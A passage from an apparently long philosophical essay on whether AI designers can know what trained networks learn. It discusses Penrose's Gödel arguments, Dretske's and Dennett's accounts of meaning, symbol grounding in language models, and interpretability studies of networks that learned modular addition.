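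The engineers gain nothing in step 4 either. They can prove that if Q(M) is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, but Q(M) can prove this too, as the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in his contribution to the *Psyche* discussion. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) noted that a sound system cannot prove its own consistency. The builders are therefore ahead of the robots only if they have their own grounds for believing that Q(M) is consistent. They may have good evidence. If a million of the robots' statements were checked independently and all were right, it would be sensible to trust the next one. But such evidence is not a proof, and the robots could have it too. Chalmers saw no contradiction in a system learning of its own consistency from outside evidence, because that evidence is not part of the system's internal resources.

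Builders do see past the machine in one common arrangement, where a trained network proposes proofs and a short program written by people accepts only those that follow from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Whatever happens inside the network, every accepted theorem is a theorem of Peano arithmetic. The builders have good reason to think Peano arithmetic is consistent. Lucas mentions a proof by the logician Gerhard Gentzen, though it uses principles from outside Peano arithmetic that someone could question in turn. If the builders accept Gentzen's proof, they can assert Con(PA), and they know the checker will never accept a proof of it. They can do this without knowing anything about the network's training, but if they removed the checker and relied on the network's own certainty, even complete knowledge of its training would not be enough.

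The same reasoning works in the other direction. If people restricted themselves to Peano arithmetic and built a machine that used second-order arithmetic, the machine could prove Con(PA) and the people could not. Gödel's theorem is about what different systems can prove, regardless of who built what.

### Rules as complicated as the network

Earlier in the book, Penrose had tried to show that people could verify the soundness of any system of axioms and rules that captured their own reasoning. He argued that they could check the system piece by piece, because they would see that each axiom is true, and it is hard to believe that their reasoning could rest on rules they regard as "fundamentally dubious".

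Chalmers objected that a computational system need not be built from axioms and rules. It might be a simulation of a whole brain, or a neural network that works on a statement for a while and then answers yes or no. A result by the logician William Craig guarantees that an equivalent system of axioms and rules exists. But Chalmers pointed out that its "rules" may be about as complicated as the original network, and that we have no reason to expect people to see that they are valid.

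Craig's method shows that axioms for a program's theorems may explain very little. Suppose a program prints its theorems one after another. The first axiom is the first theorem, the second axiom is the second theorem written twice and joined by "and", the third is the third theorem written three times, and so on. These sentences can serve as axioms because anyone can check whether a given sentence is on the list by counting the repetitions, running the program until it has printed that many theorems, and comparing the repeated sentence with the last one printed. The axioms have exactly the same consequences as the program's output, but reading them teaches nothing about why any of the theorems is true or how the program found it.

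The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that size alone was enough to defeat the argument. His *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995) continues Penrose's dialogue. The robot has only pretended to shut down, and its maker is Penrose in a mask. The robot tells him that he never wrote out the Gödel sentence he keeps mentioning. He only named it and outlined a procedure for deriving it from the robots' reasoning program. That program has grown through decades of machine learning, and Penrose could not read it in a lifetime, while the Gödel sentences would take even longer. The robot, however, has a model of Penrose from scans of his brain, and can express it in several hundred billion axioms. It can also assert the Gödel sentence of the other robots' shared system, because it has a separate system of its own for certifying proofs.

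Penrose answered that he had never proposed to read the finished program. He had started from M because he expected the program to be almost unimaginably complicated. He added that the procedures of AI cannot be unknowable, or nobody would have a reason to try them.

Penrose's answer to the complaint about size is a good one, because the engineers can state the consistency of Q(M) without looking at the finished program: "if we run M, collect the assured statements and draw all their consequences, we will never reach 0 = 1". The length of this sentence when written out in full depends on M. It could be short if the robots learned from a simple simulated world, and very long if M had to include the training text of a modern language model. But understanding the sentence, even if it fits on a page, gives the engineers no reason to believe it, so Penrose's answer leaves open how they would know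 that it is true.

### Certainty about one's own soundness

The robot in Penrose's story does not need to inspect Q(M) to decide whether it is sound. It already trusts its own methods, and it supposes that Q(M) describes them. Penrose regarded this as the central new argument of the book and complained that only Chalmers had dealt with it. He restated it for a human mathematician. Let F be a formal system that contains everything people can prove. The mathematician says:

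"I don't know whether I am F. But if I am, then F is sound, because my methods of proof are sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, is then sound too. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, and F′ ought to be able to derive it too. So I am not F."

Chalmers found this argument much better than the earlier ones and free of their obvious flaws. He located the trouble in the premise that the mathematician is certain of being sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, another of the commentators, he showed that this certainty leads to a contradiction even if the reasoner is not a computer. Write B(A) for "the reasoner believes A". He made four assumptions:

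1. If the reasoner can assert A with certainty, it can also assert B(A).
2. The reasoner knows that if it believes A, and believes that A implies C, it believes C.
3. The reasoner knows that if it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
4. The reasoner asserts that it does not believe anything contradictory.

If the reasoner knows Peano arithmetic, Gödel's construction gives a sentence H that is provably equivalent to "I do not believe H". The reasoner can then argue, "If I believed H, I would believe that I do not believe H, since the two are equivalent. By the third assumption, I would also believe that I do believe H. So I would believe a contradiction. But I don't believe contradictions, so I do not believe H." This conclusion is equivalent to H, so the reasoner has proved H. By the first assumption, it can now assert that it believes H, but it has already shown that believing H means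 believing a contradiction.

The derivation does not require F, or any other assumption that the reasoner is a program. Chalmers concluded that Penrose had blamed the wrong premise. People may well be sound, but they cannot be certain of it in the way the argument requires. Someone could reject one of the first three assumptions instead, though Chalmers observed that Penrose relies on assumptions of that kind himself.

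Penrose replied that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it is careful about what it asserts. He described a reasoner that asserts every true never-halting statement, denies every false one, and asserts nothing else. No computer could do this, but such a reasoner is logically possible. It can reflect privately that all its assertions are true. Chalmers's sentence H causes no trouble, because for a reasoner that is not a program, "I do not believe H" is not a never-halting statement, so the reasoner never asserts it. Penrose had restricted the robots' assured statements in the same way.

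For a reasoner that is a program, however, the corresponding sentence is a never-halting statement, the claim that a search through the program's assertions will never find that very sentence. The contradiction therefore returns for programs, and Penrose took this as evidence that mathematicians are not programs. But a mechanist can reply that a program could assert only truths and privately believe in its own soundness, as long as it never used that belief to derive a new assured statement. On this account, the robot in the story goes wrong when it turns its self-trust into a proof, and a sound robot would not take that step. To rule this out, Penrose would have to show that a sound mathematician may take it. His example of the private reflections does not show that, because the reflections never affect what the reasoner asserts.

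Logicians have since tried to state the argument exactly. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that it seems to use the notions of truth and knowability without restriction, which makes its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or require further presuppositions. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version. It does describe a theory in which Penrose's general strategy yields a sound argument, but calls that argument implausible because it depends on a pathological feature.

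### Gödel's theorem-proving machine

Gödel believed that the human mind is not a machine, but he did not think his theorems proved it. In a 1951 lecture, which Koellner discusses in detail, he claimed only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. This follows because, if some machine proved exactly what people can prove, and all of it was true, neither the machine nor people could prove the machine's Gödel sentence.

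He therefore allowed that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist. In that case, he told the logician Hao Wang, either people would not know its exact specification or they would not know that it works correctly. He thought such a machine highly unlikely for other reasons. But if it did exist, its builders could not see past its axioms. They might have its full specification and still be unable to prove that what it printed was true.

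One step in the same lecture resembles the designers' argument. Gödel said that if there are mathematical problems people can never solve, then mathematics is apparently not our own creation, because "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". Peano arithmetic combined with the Riemann hypothesis seems to be a counterexample, because people put that system together and do not know whether it is consistent. Gödel could reply that consistency is a fact about numbers, and that people did not create the numbers. But then the builders of a theorem-proving machine did not create the facts that make its axioms true or false either, so they need not know those facts.

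Penrose agreed that Gödel's machine is logically possible but found it very far-fetched. It would have to deal correctly with questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and our remote ancestors did not survive by answering such questions. He did not see how deliberate engineering could produce it either. In the same reply, he wrote that he did not believe a robot under computer control could converse as fluently as the one in his story. Language models now routinely converse that fluently, and some AI systems write mathematical proofs. These systems do not show that Gödel's machine exists, but they weaken arguments that rely on the difficulty of imagining how learning could produce such abilities.

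In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf made a related point against Lucas. Constructing a system's Gödel sentence requires understanding the system well, and the system that describes a human mind might be too complex for anyone to understand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benacerraf concluded that either no formal system captures all human arithmetical ability, or any system that does has no axioms that people can comprehend.

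Lucas answered that he would have help. The philosopher Michael Dummett had suggested that all the mathematicians in the world could assist him, and Lucas added that computers could translate a huge printout of machine code into a more transparent language. Researchers who study neural networks are now attempting something like this translation, which might well let them find the system's rules and write down its Gödel sentence. But the axioms of Peano arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis are already transparent, and nobody can tell from reading them whether they are consistent.

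Koellner examined the dispute with a formal theory of what a given machine can prove, what an idealised human mind can prove, and what is true. He made generous assumptions in favour of Lucas and Penrose: the idealised mind knows every truth of pure logic, including truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, and everything it proves is true. The theory proves Gödel's either-or claim. It also proves the conditional that Lucas needed, that if the mind can prove that a machine is sound, it can prove something that the machine cannot. But the theory cannot prove that the mind differs from every machine.

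Koellner separates three claims. The first is that some machine proves exactly what the idealised mind proves, which William Reinhardt showed is compatible with the theory. The second is that the mind knows that some such machine exists, which Timothy Carlson showed is also compatible. The third is that the mind knows, of a particular machine, that it proves exactly what the mind proves. Only the third leads to a contradiction. The second can hold without the third, just as a person can know that some raffle ticket will win without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose mistakenly inferred the impossibility of the first claim from the impossibility of the third.

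These results deal with the earlier arguments. Penrose's argument from the assumption "I am F" applies the notions of truth and provability to sentences that are themselves about truth and provability, which Koellner's first theory does not allow. A second paper, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), gives a system that does allow this and proves Gödel's either-or claim in it too.

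No one knows which of Gödel's alternatives is true, or whether some new principle about truth or proof could decide between them. Koellner also doubts that the question is well posed, because it is unclear what an idealised human mind is supposed to be able to prove. Trained networks raise a similar difficulty. Penrose's robots mark certain statements as assured, but a language model may affirm a statement and then deny it when someone rewords the question. To construct Q(M) for such a model, someone would first have to decide which of its statements to count. They might count those that it affirms every time in a hundred trials, or only those for which it also offers a proof. Each choice gives a different formal system with a different Gödel sentence, and M does not determine which of these systems contains the model's axioms.

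## The view that learning gives a system meanings of its own

Some philosophers hold that a machine can acquire meanings that nobody gave it, provided that it learns. They can accept that a program with every step written out means only what its programmers meant, but they deny that this is true of a system whose states acquired their functions through the system's own history. Their view is about what a system's internal states mean, which is a separate question from what the system can prove, the subject of the arguments from Gödel's theorem.

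### Turing's child machine

When Turing defined the machines he was asking about in 1950, he wanted to include those whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, because their method had been largely experimental. He settled on digital computers because the broader definition might have included a person grown from a single human cell. But under his plan for programming those computers, the builder would again be unable to say how the machine works.

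Turing estimated that sixty people writing code for fifty years might produce a program that could pass for a person in conversation, if they never had to throw anything away. He thought it would be better to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

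The educated machine would have rules about how to reason, such as not using a slow method once someone has proved another to be quicker. The teacher might supply some of these rules, and the machine might produce others by generalising from experience. The rules it produced would be working assumptions that no designer had put in. Turing expected readers to find it paradoxical that a machine could change its rules, since they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the rules describing all its behaviour never change, and that learning changes only more modest rules, which hold for a time. The designers' argument starts from the claim that they know the core algorithm, but in a machine like this they could know all the permanent rules without knowing any of the temporary ones.

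Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that the machines of her day could think for themselves. But the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital computer that learns. He also noticed that other people had added the word "only" to Lovelace's statement that a machine can do what we know how to order it to do. When critics said that machines never do anything really new, he asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by their teachers.

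Turing wrote that in ordinary computing, people try to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher of a learning machine works without that picture, largely ignorant of what is happening inside. But the teacher's ignorance affects only who can see a meaning. An argument that the meaning belongs to the machine also needs an account of how a state comes to mean anything.

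### How a state could get a job by learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed such an account in the 1980s. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) described the account in order to criticise it, and quoted from letters Dretske sent him.

Dretske started from things that carry information whether or not anyone intends them to. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is pressing the button, as long as the wiring is sound. If a short circuit sets it off, the ring does not indicate a visitor, even though the bell is meant to announce visitors. Indication in this sense is never wrong, so it cannot fully explain the meaning of thoughts, which can be. Dretske therefore added that a state means what it has the function of indicating, and that it misrepresents when it occurs without that thing. The doorbell got its function from the people who installed it. Dretske was looking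 for states whose functions don't depend on anyone's purposes, and he thought learning could produce them.

Suppose that some cells in a young rat's brain fire when a certain smell is in the air. At first the firing has no effect on where the rat goes. The smell often comes from food, and as the rat learns this, the firing starts to steer it towards the source. The cells now control the rat's movements because their firing has coincided with food, so on this account they have the function of indicating food, even though nobody assigned it to them. If someone later sprays the scent in an empty room, the cells fire and misrepresent the room as containing food.

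Dretske thought that the computers of his time had no access to what their symbols stood for. But he told Dennett that people could in principle build an artifact that acquired original meaning, though not one that had it from the moment it was built. Any function the engineers gave the machine's states would be an assigned one, however well they foresaw its surroundings. After a period of learning, those states could have functions of their own.

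The adding networks fit this account well. Before training, their weights are random and no activation has a job. Training builds up the pattern that tracks "undecided" columns because the network gets more sums right when later parts use that pattern. By Dretske's standard, the pattern then has the job of indicating an undecided column, even though the researchers did not assign it this job.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the account needs a sharp line between the learning period, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, and the time afterwards, when it can be wrong. He questioned whether there is such a line. Trained networks do have something like one, because developers stop training and fix the weights. But developers choose that moment for their own convenience, and they may resume training later.

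Dennett asked why learning should be special. If trial and error in one lifetime can give an internal state a function, then trial and error over the history of a species should be able to do the same for inborn states. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. It has had no time to learn anything, yet the behaviour has the obvious function of removing competitors for food. Dretske answered that there are no inborn beliefs or concepts. His opponents can accept that the chick has no beliefs about competitors and still say that its behaviour has a function that no person gave it.

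### A vending machine in Panama and a robot with a passenger

Dennett's own aim was to show that people do not have a special kind of meaning that artifacts must lack. His first case is a drinks machine with a device that tests for US quarters. When a coin passes the test, the device enters a state Dennett calls Q, which we can read as "this is a US quarter". Sometimes a worthless metal disc also puts the device into Q. We call that a mistake only because the people who made and own the device want it to detect quarters.

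Now someone moves the machine to Panama. Quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 pass the same tests as US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. If a Panamanian drinks company chose the device because it detects quarter-balboas, then state Q now means "this is a quarter-balboa", even though nothing inside the device has changed, and accepting a US quarter is the mistake. If the device reached Panama by accident, state Q has neither meaning when it accepts its first coin there, though somebody may soon put the device to use.

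Most philosophers would call the device a clear case of derived meaning. Dennett thought that human thoughts work the same way. In one thought experiment, a man called Jones is moved to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to a different species, "schmorses". He sees one and has the thought he would normally have on seeing a horse. Believers in original meaning say that there is a fact about whether he is wrongly thinking that the animal is a horse or rightly thinking that it is a schmorse. Dennett replied that only the function of Jones's state could decide this, as with the coin tester, and that functions depend on history and surroundings.

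In the second case, a man who wants to be alive in 2401 plans to sleep in a refrigerated capsule. He cannot rely on his descendants to look after it, so he builds a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. He will be unconscious for four centuries, so the robot has to make its own plans. It may have to compete for fuel with robots that carry other sleepers, or form alliances with them. It works out secondary goals, some of which take a hundred years. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its passenger.

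Anyone who thinks that artifacts have only derived meaning must say that this robot only appears to plan and decide, because it exists to protect the sleeper. Dennett argued that the same would then be true of us, because on the biologist Richard Dawkins's account, our bodies are survival machines for our genes. Our interests can differ from those of our genes, just as the robot's goals can come to differ from the sleeper's. Dennett accepted that our meanings are derived, like the robot's. He was willing to call only natural selection original, and it represents nothing.

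Dennett admitted that the robot had an engineer with intentions and foresight, while natural selection has neither. If original meaning is meaning that does not come from an outside interpreter, then people have it, because natural selection interprets nothing. A critic such as Searle can still say that the robot lacks it, but not because the robot had an engineer. Many religious people believe that God designed them for a purpose, and they do not conclude that their thoughts have only borrowed meaning. It would be strange to insist on that conclusion even if they are right about their origin.

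### The objection that designers choose the objective

A trained network falls between the robot and the rat. The routine that adjusts its weights doesn't plan or interpret anything, but engineers chose what the routine rewards. Samuel would have said that any function a state acquires through training therefore belongs to the engineers.

Wojciech Kryszak made a similar objection in a comment on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. His example was a PID controller, a common device that can keep an oven at a set temperature. People tune the controller until it works well, just as they train a network. He asked why it should matter that they understand the controller almost completely but shape the network haphazardly, when a human judges success in both cases.

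Tuning and training determine different things. A PID controller adds up three quantities: the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. Engineers choose these quantities in advance, and tuning sets only how much weight each one gets, as in Samuel's checkers program. With the adding networks, the researchers scored the answers, and training determined which quantities the network would track to produce them.

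One reply to the objection draws on evolution. Natural selection kept the traits that helped our ancestors reproduce, but a mathematician who thinks about prime numbers is not thinking about reproduction. So a system's states can be about something quite different from the standard that shaped the system.

A defender of Samuel can answer that our thoughts can't get their meaning from evolution's intentions, because evolution has none. Parents and teachers do have intentions, and they often choose what to praise with a particular kind of adult in mind, yet the child's ideas are still the child's own. Raising a child is therefore a closer comparison to training a network, but an incomplete one. A child feels hunger, fear and affection before any teaching begins and may grow up to reject what the teachers wanted, whereas a network may have no aims except those its designers reward.

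These replies work better for what a state tracks than for whose purpose it serves. A guide dog stops at the kerb because its trainers wanted it to, but it is the dog that notices the kerb. In the same way, a network's purposes could all come from its designers, as Samuel thought, while some of its states carried meanings that the designers never assigned. (The dog could already notice things before it met its trainers, of course. We need a separate argument that a network can.)

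### Symbol grounding

The adding networks are an easy case because the columns they track are part of their input, whereas the coconuts a language model writes about are not part of its input. In early AI, programmers connected words to things by hand. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, developed at MIT in 1968, followed English instructions about a simulated world of toy blocks. Hand-written rules specified what "red" and "block" referred to in that world, and the program contained an explicit axiom that no two blocks can be in the same place.

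In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could be meaningful in themselves, without a person to interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. It resembles trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each unfamiliar shape you look up is defined by more unfamiliar shapes, so you never learn what any of them stand for.

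Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus listens in, learns the statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and answers both of them. It has never seen a coconut on land and knows no English, so its messages seem to mean something only to the castaways. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the paper behind the later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. In their version, the octopus succeeds at everything, and they argued that language models could nevertheless have meanings of their own.

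They first distinguished five things people call grounding. Four of them link a representation to other representations: to sensory impressions, to other words, to a store of facts, or to what another speaker has in mind. None of these four explains how representations connect to the world. Explaining that requires the fifth kind, referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it stands for.

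Harnad's own solution was to tie symbols to sensory patterns. To show why this is not enough, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagined brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its representation of the word "football" would have rich links to sights, sounds and kicking movements. But the network, like a language model, would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world.

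They then set two conditions for referential grounding, drawn from theories like Dretske's. A state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution or learning must have kept the state because it carries that information. Some neurons in the visual cortex meet both conditions, since they fire when an edge is in view and evolution kept them because they do. In some optical illusions, these neurons misrepresent by firing where there is no edge.

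Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the training text live in the world and their writing reflects it. Coelho Mollo and Millière cited experiments by Patel and Pavlick on GPT-3, a model trained only on text. Patel and Pavlick gave it some colour names with their numerical codes and asked for the codes of other colours, and it did well. They also showed it small grids of text characters with examples of words such as "left" and "north". It could apply these words to new grids, even rotated ones, which smaller models could not do. This is good evidence that information about colours and directions reached the model through text, but it does not show that training gave any internal state the function of carrying that information.

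For that second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière relied mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot more helpful, less harmful and more accurate. The accuracy of an answer about uranium depends on uranium itself, so if training keeps a state because it helps the model give true answers about uranium, the state acquires the function of carrying information about uranium. They were more tentative about models trained only to predict text, though they thought one that predicts legal moves in a board game might meet the condition. The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), still holds that language models can meet both conditions without a body or any input besides text.

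None of this was meant to show that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asked what grounding achieves if it does not show understanding. At the least, it would give a model the right causal history, which some accounts of understanding require.

### The objection that the text is borrowed

Wolfgang Stegemann, who also commented on the 2026 post, rejected the whole approach. In his view, meaning enters a language model from outside, through the people who write the training text, set the targets and interpret the output. A thermometer's reading correlates with the temperature, but a thermometer understands nothing, and he thought that more complicated causes would not change this in principle. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that correlation is not enough, which is why they have a second condition, and they do not claim that the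 models understand. Stegemann's remaining objection is that the meanings originally came from people.

But people also get most of their meanings from others. Few of us have been near enriched uranium. We learned the word from teachers, books and news reports, and we still think and talk about uranium itself. If learning the word this way does not make our thoughts about uranium any less ours, the same kind of learning should not prevent a language model from having meanings of its own.

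Harnad had already explained where he thought this comparison fails. In *Vector Grounding?*, a 2023 reply to the first version of the paper, he agreed that people learn most words through other words. He reported that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But a person must learn those 1,000, or some similar set, by recognising and handling the things they stand for. Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, could learn from other people's descriptions because she could connect them to her own experience of touch and movement. A language model has learned no words this way, so Harnad concluded that its words have meaning only for us. He thought a robot that learned to recognise and handle things for itself might do better.

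This limits the comparison with upbringing. A child who learns about uranium from a book already knows what metal feels like, and a text-only model has nothing comparable. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference. They also describe newer robot models, which learn from images, language and their own movements together. Training keeps some states in these models because they help the robot change the world in a certain way, so Harnad's objection has less force against them.

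Harnad's question also differs partly from Coelho Mollo and Millière's. Harnad asks what words mean to the system, and he wrote that he did not really know what "intrinsic meaning" meant. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a state has the function of carrying information about something. A state could have that function even if nothing means anything to the system, just as the cuckoo chick's behaviour has a function that the chick knows nothing about.

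The argument from fine-tuning has a more specific problem, which is that the people who rate a chatbot's answers can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If the raters share a mistake about uranium, training will favour states that help the model repeat it. The function of such a state might then be to indicate what raters believe, and it would indicate facts about uranium only when the raters happened to be right. This problem is smaller when a computer checks the result, for example by running a program the model has written. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that it remains an unsolved problem.

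Even if the raters were mistaken, though, the state would be about something outside the text, namely people's opinions. The designers wanted the model to track the truth about uranium, so they would not have intended this meaning. Mistaken raters therefore make it harder to say that every meaning in the model comes from its designers.

### Meanings that are a system's own and still open to others

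A system can have meanings of its own that others can discover, like the thoughts of the woman in the brain scanner. The edge-detecting neurons have meaning without an outside interpreter, but neuroscientists worked out what they respond to, and researchers did the same with the pattern for undecided columns. A biologist can explain why a cuckoo chick pushes eggs out of the nest even though the chick cannot.

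On accounts that give a network meanings of its own, what a state means depends on what the state correlated with during training and on how it helped the network succeed. An inspector can investigate both, and the network has no automatic advantage in knowing them. Dennett drew the same conclusion about people, arguing that if functions give our thoughts their meaning, we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean.

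Reading the meanings may still be very hard. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states could have partly or wholly "alien" contents, because training rewards models for different things from those that shaped human minds. A model might track a feature of the world that helps it predict text but that people have no concept for. An inspector could find the state and see when it occurs, but still have no word for what it stands for. This difficulty would come from the unfamiliar content, and it would be just as great if the meaning were derived.

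The vending machine illustrates another limit on inspection. Its coin tester is physically the same in Panama as it was in the United States, so we could not learn which coin its state now stands for by taking it apart. If history gives a network's states their meaning, the same states in two networks with identical weights could also have different meanings. An inspector would then need to know the network's training history as well as its weights, and the designers are the people most likely to have that information.

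## Does knowing the training procedure tell designers what was learned?

Designers usually have a network's whole training history: the code, the data and often the random numbers it started from. If the first three steps of the designers' argument are right, this should be enough to work out what the network learned, because anyone who knows the core algorithm and its inputs can see what follows from them. The fairest test of these steps is a network small enough for its designers to know every detail of its training.

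### A network that adds by turning

In arithmetic modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock, so 50 + 100 is 150 − 113, or 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add this way, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible questions. Each number reached the network as a bare label, so nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50. The training code was general-purpose and included a penalty on large weights, but contained no trigonometry.

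The trained network nevertheless places each number at an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On the simplest such circle, the numbers would be in order, each about 3.19 degrees (360 divided by 113) after the last. Then 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 100 is at 318.6. Their angles add up to 477.9 degrees, a full turn plus 117.9, which is the angle for 37.

The network did not use that circle. It used five others, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of these small steps apart. On the first of the five, 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 100 at 140.2, and the number at their total, 210.3, is again 37. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which give the position of a point on the circle, and it finds the point for the sum with two identities from school trigonometry:

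cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For x = 70.1° and y = 140.2°, these come to about −0.86 and −0.50, the cosine and sine of 210.3°. The last part of the network scores each answer by the cosine of the angle between its point and the point at 210.3°. The right answer, 37, gets the maximum of 1. But 45 is one step away on this circle and gets 0.998, so a single circle hardly separates the two. On the circle with steps of 35, 45 is almost opposite 37 and gets −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

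*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this a clever algorithm. Nobody who set up the training had to think of it.

The first clue was that the network's activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Such waves might accompany the computation without driving it, so the researchers tested whether the network relied on them. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the network's error rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70 percent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with trigonometric formulas fitted to them, and the accuracy did not change. When they blocked the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the output layer reads the middle layer, the network did worse than random guessing.

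Nanda and colleagues describe the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, which slightly overstates the result, because 79 units fit the formulas less well and the predicted scores account for 95 percent of the variation in the real ones. But the interventions leave little doubt about the method, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports a replication.

Watching the training would not have revealed the method. The network soon answered all the practice questions correctly but did badly on the others, as though it had memorised the answers. Only after about 10,000 passes through the practice questions did it begin to get the rest right, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Yet the rotation method had been forming since about pass 1,400. Nanda and colleagues could detect this because they knew which five frequencies to look for, which they had learned from the finished network.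 The designers had chosen to penalise large weights, and without that penalty or something similar the network never got beyond memorising, but making this choice did not tell them what method the network would learn.

### Other settings and other methods

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a designer who knows how one such network adds cannot safely assume that the next will add the same way. They trained two designs to add modulo 59. The first, a standard transformer, placed numbers on circles and added their angles, a method they call the Clock. In the second, they fixed the attention so that the network always weighted the two numbers equally. This network also placed numbers on circles, but it then took the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle, a method they call the Pizza.

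For example, on a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of the 3, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4. The midpoint between 8 and 10 lies in the direction of the 9, which is on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, since 18 hours after midnight is 6 o'clock. To find the sum, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum.

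This weakness helped the researchers identify the method. In the second design, the score of the right answer depended on how far apart the two numbers were, which would not happen if the network were adding angles. The network compensated for the weakness by using several circles, each with different pairs of numbers opposite each other. It got 32.8 percent of the sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three. The weights also contained three more circles that hardly affected the answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these helped earlier in training and then fell out of use.

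As the researchers varied network width and attention strength, the networks switched sharply from one method to the other. Some ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others used no circles at all. Small changes in the random starting weights could also lead to a different method, even with the same training questions.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) then argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that any number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10. The number 113 is prime, so it cannot be split up like this, but each circle still gives a rough clue. In the worked example,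 the circle with steps of 14 narrows the answer to 37 and a few numbers spaced eight apart, such as 29 and 45, and the other circles rule out all but 37. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, both transformers and simpler designs. The networks still differ in how they compute the clues, so the earlier finding of two mechanisms still holds at that level of detail.

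The 2025 paper also proves that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, the formula implies that at least nine times out of ten, six circles picked at random will be enough for the right answer to beat every other by more than a tenth of its own score. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. A designer who knows this could predict, before training a new network, that it will probably use a handful of circles. But the theory treats the choice of circles as random, and researchers arrived at it only after years of analyzing the insides of trained networks.

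Sometimes the inspector also needs the right mathematics. Networks that had learned to multiply modulo 113 looked much messier than those that had learned to add, with every frequency present. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the way the weights were analyzed. Multiplication becomes addition if we write the numbers as powers of the same number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent instead of by size, they found a few clean frequencies in the same weights and could see that the network was adding exponents on circles.

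### Running it again and knowing how it works

These experiments do not refute step 2 of the designers' argument. The final weights do follow from the code, the data and the random start. Like Penrose's engineers, someone with all three could repeat the training and get the same network, if the computer rounds in the same way. But this would only give the designers another copy of some 227,000 numbers that they already had and could not interpret.

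Knowing all of the network's behaviour would not help either, because a network using the Clock algorithm and one using the Pizza algorithm would produce the same table of all 12,769 sums.

So step 3 fails if "see" means saying what the states mean and the premises are only the training procedure. The weaker version, that the designers could have worked out the meanings, holds for these networks, because Nanda and colleagues did so by studying the weights. This result favors the designers' side, since it shows that people can read what no person wrote. But anyone with a copy of the weights could have done the same study, so having written the training code gave the designers no special advantage. Nanda and colleagues also warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a single simple task, and that larger models use bigger and more numerous circuits.

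### Rice's theorem and the cost of checking
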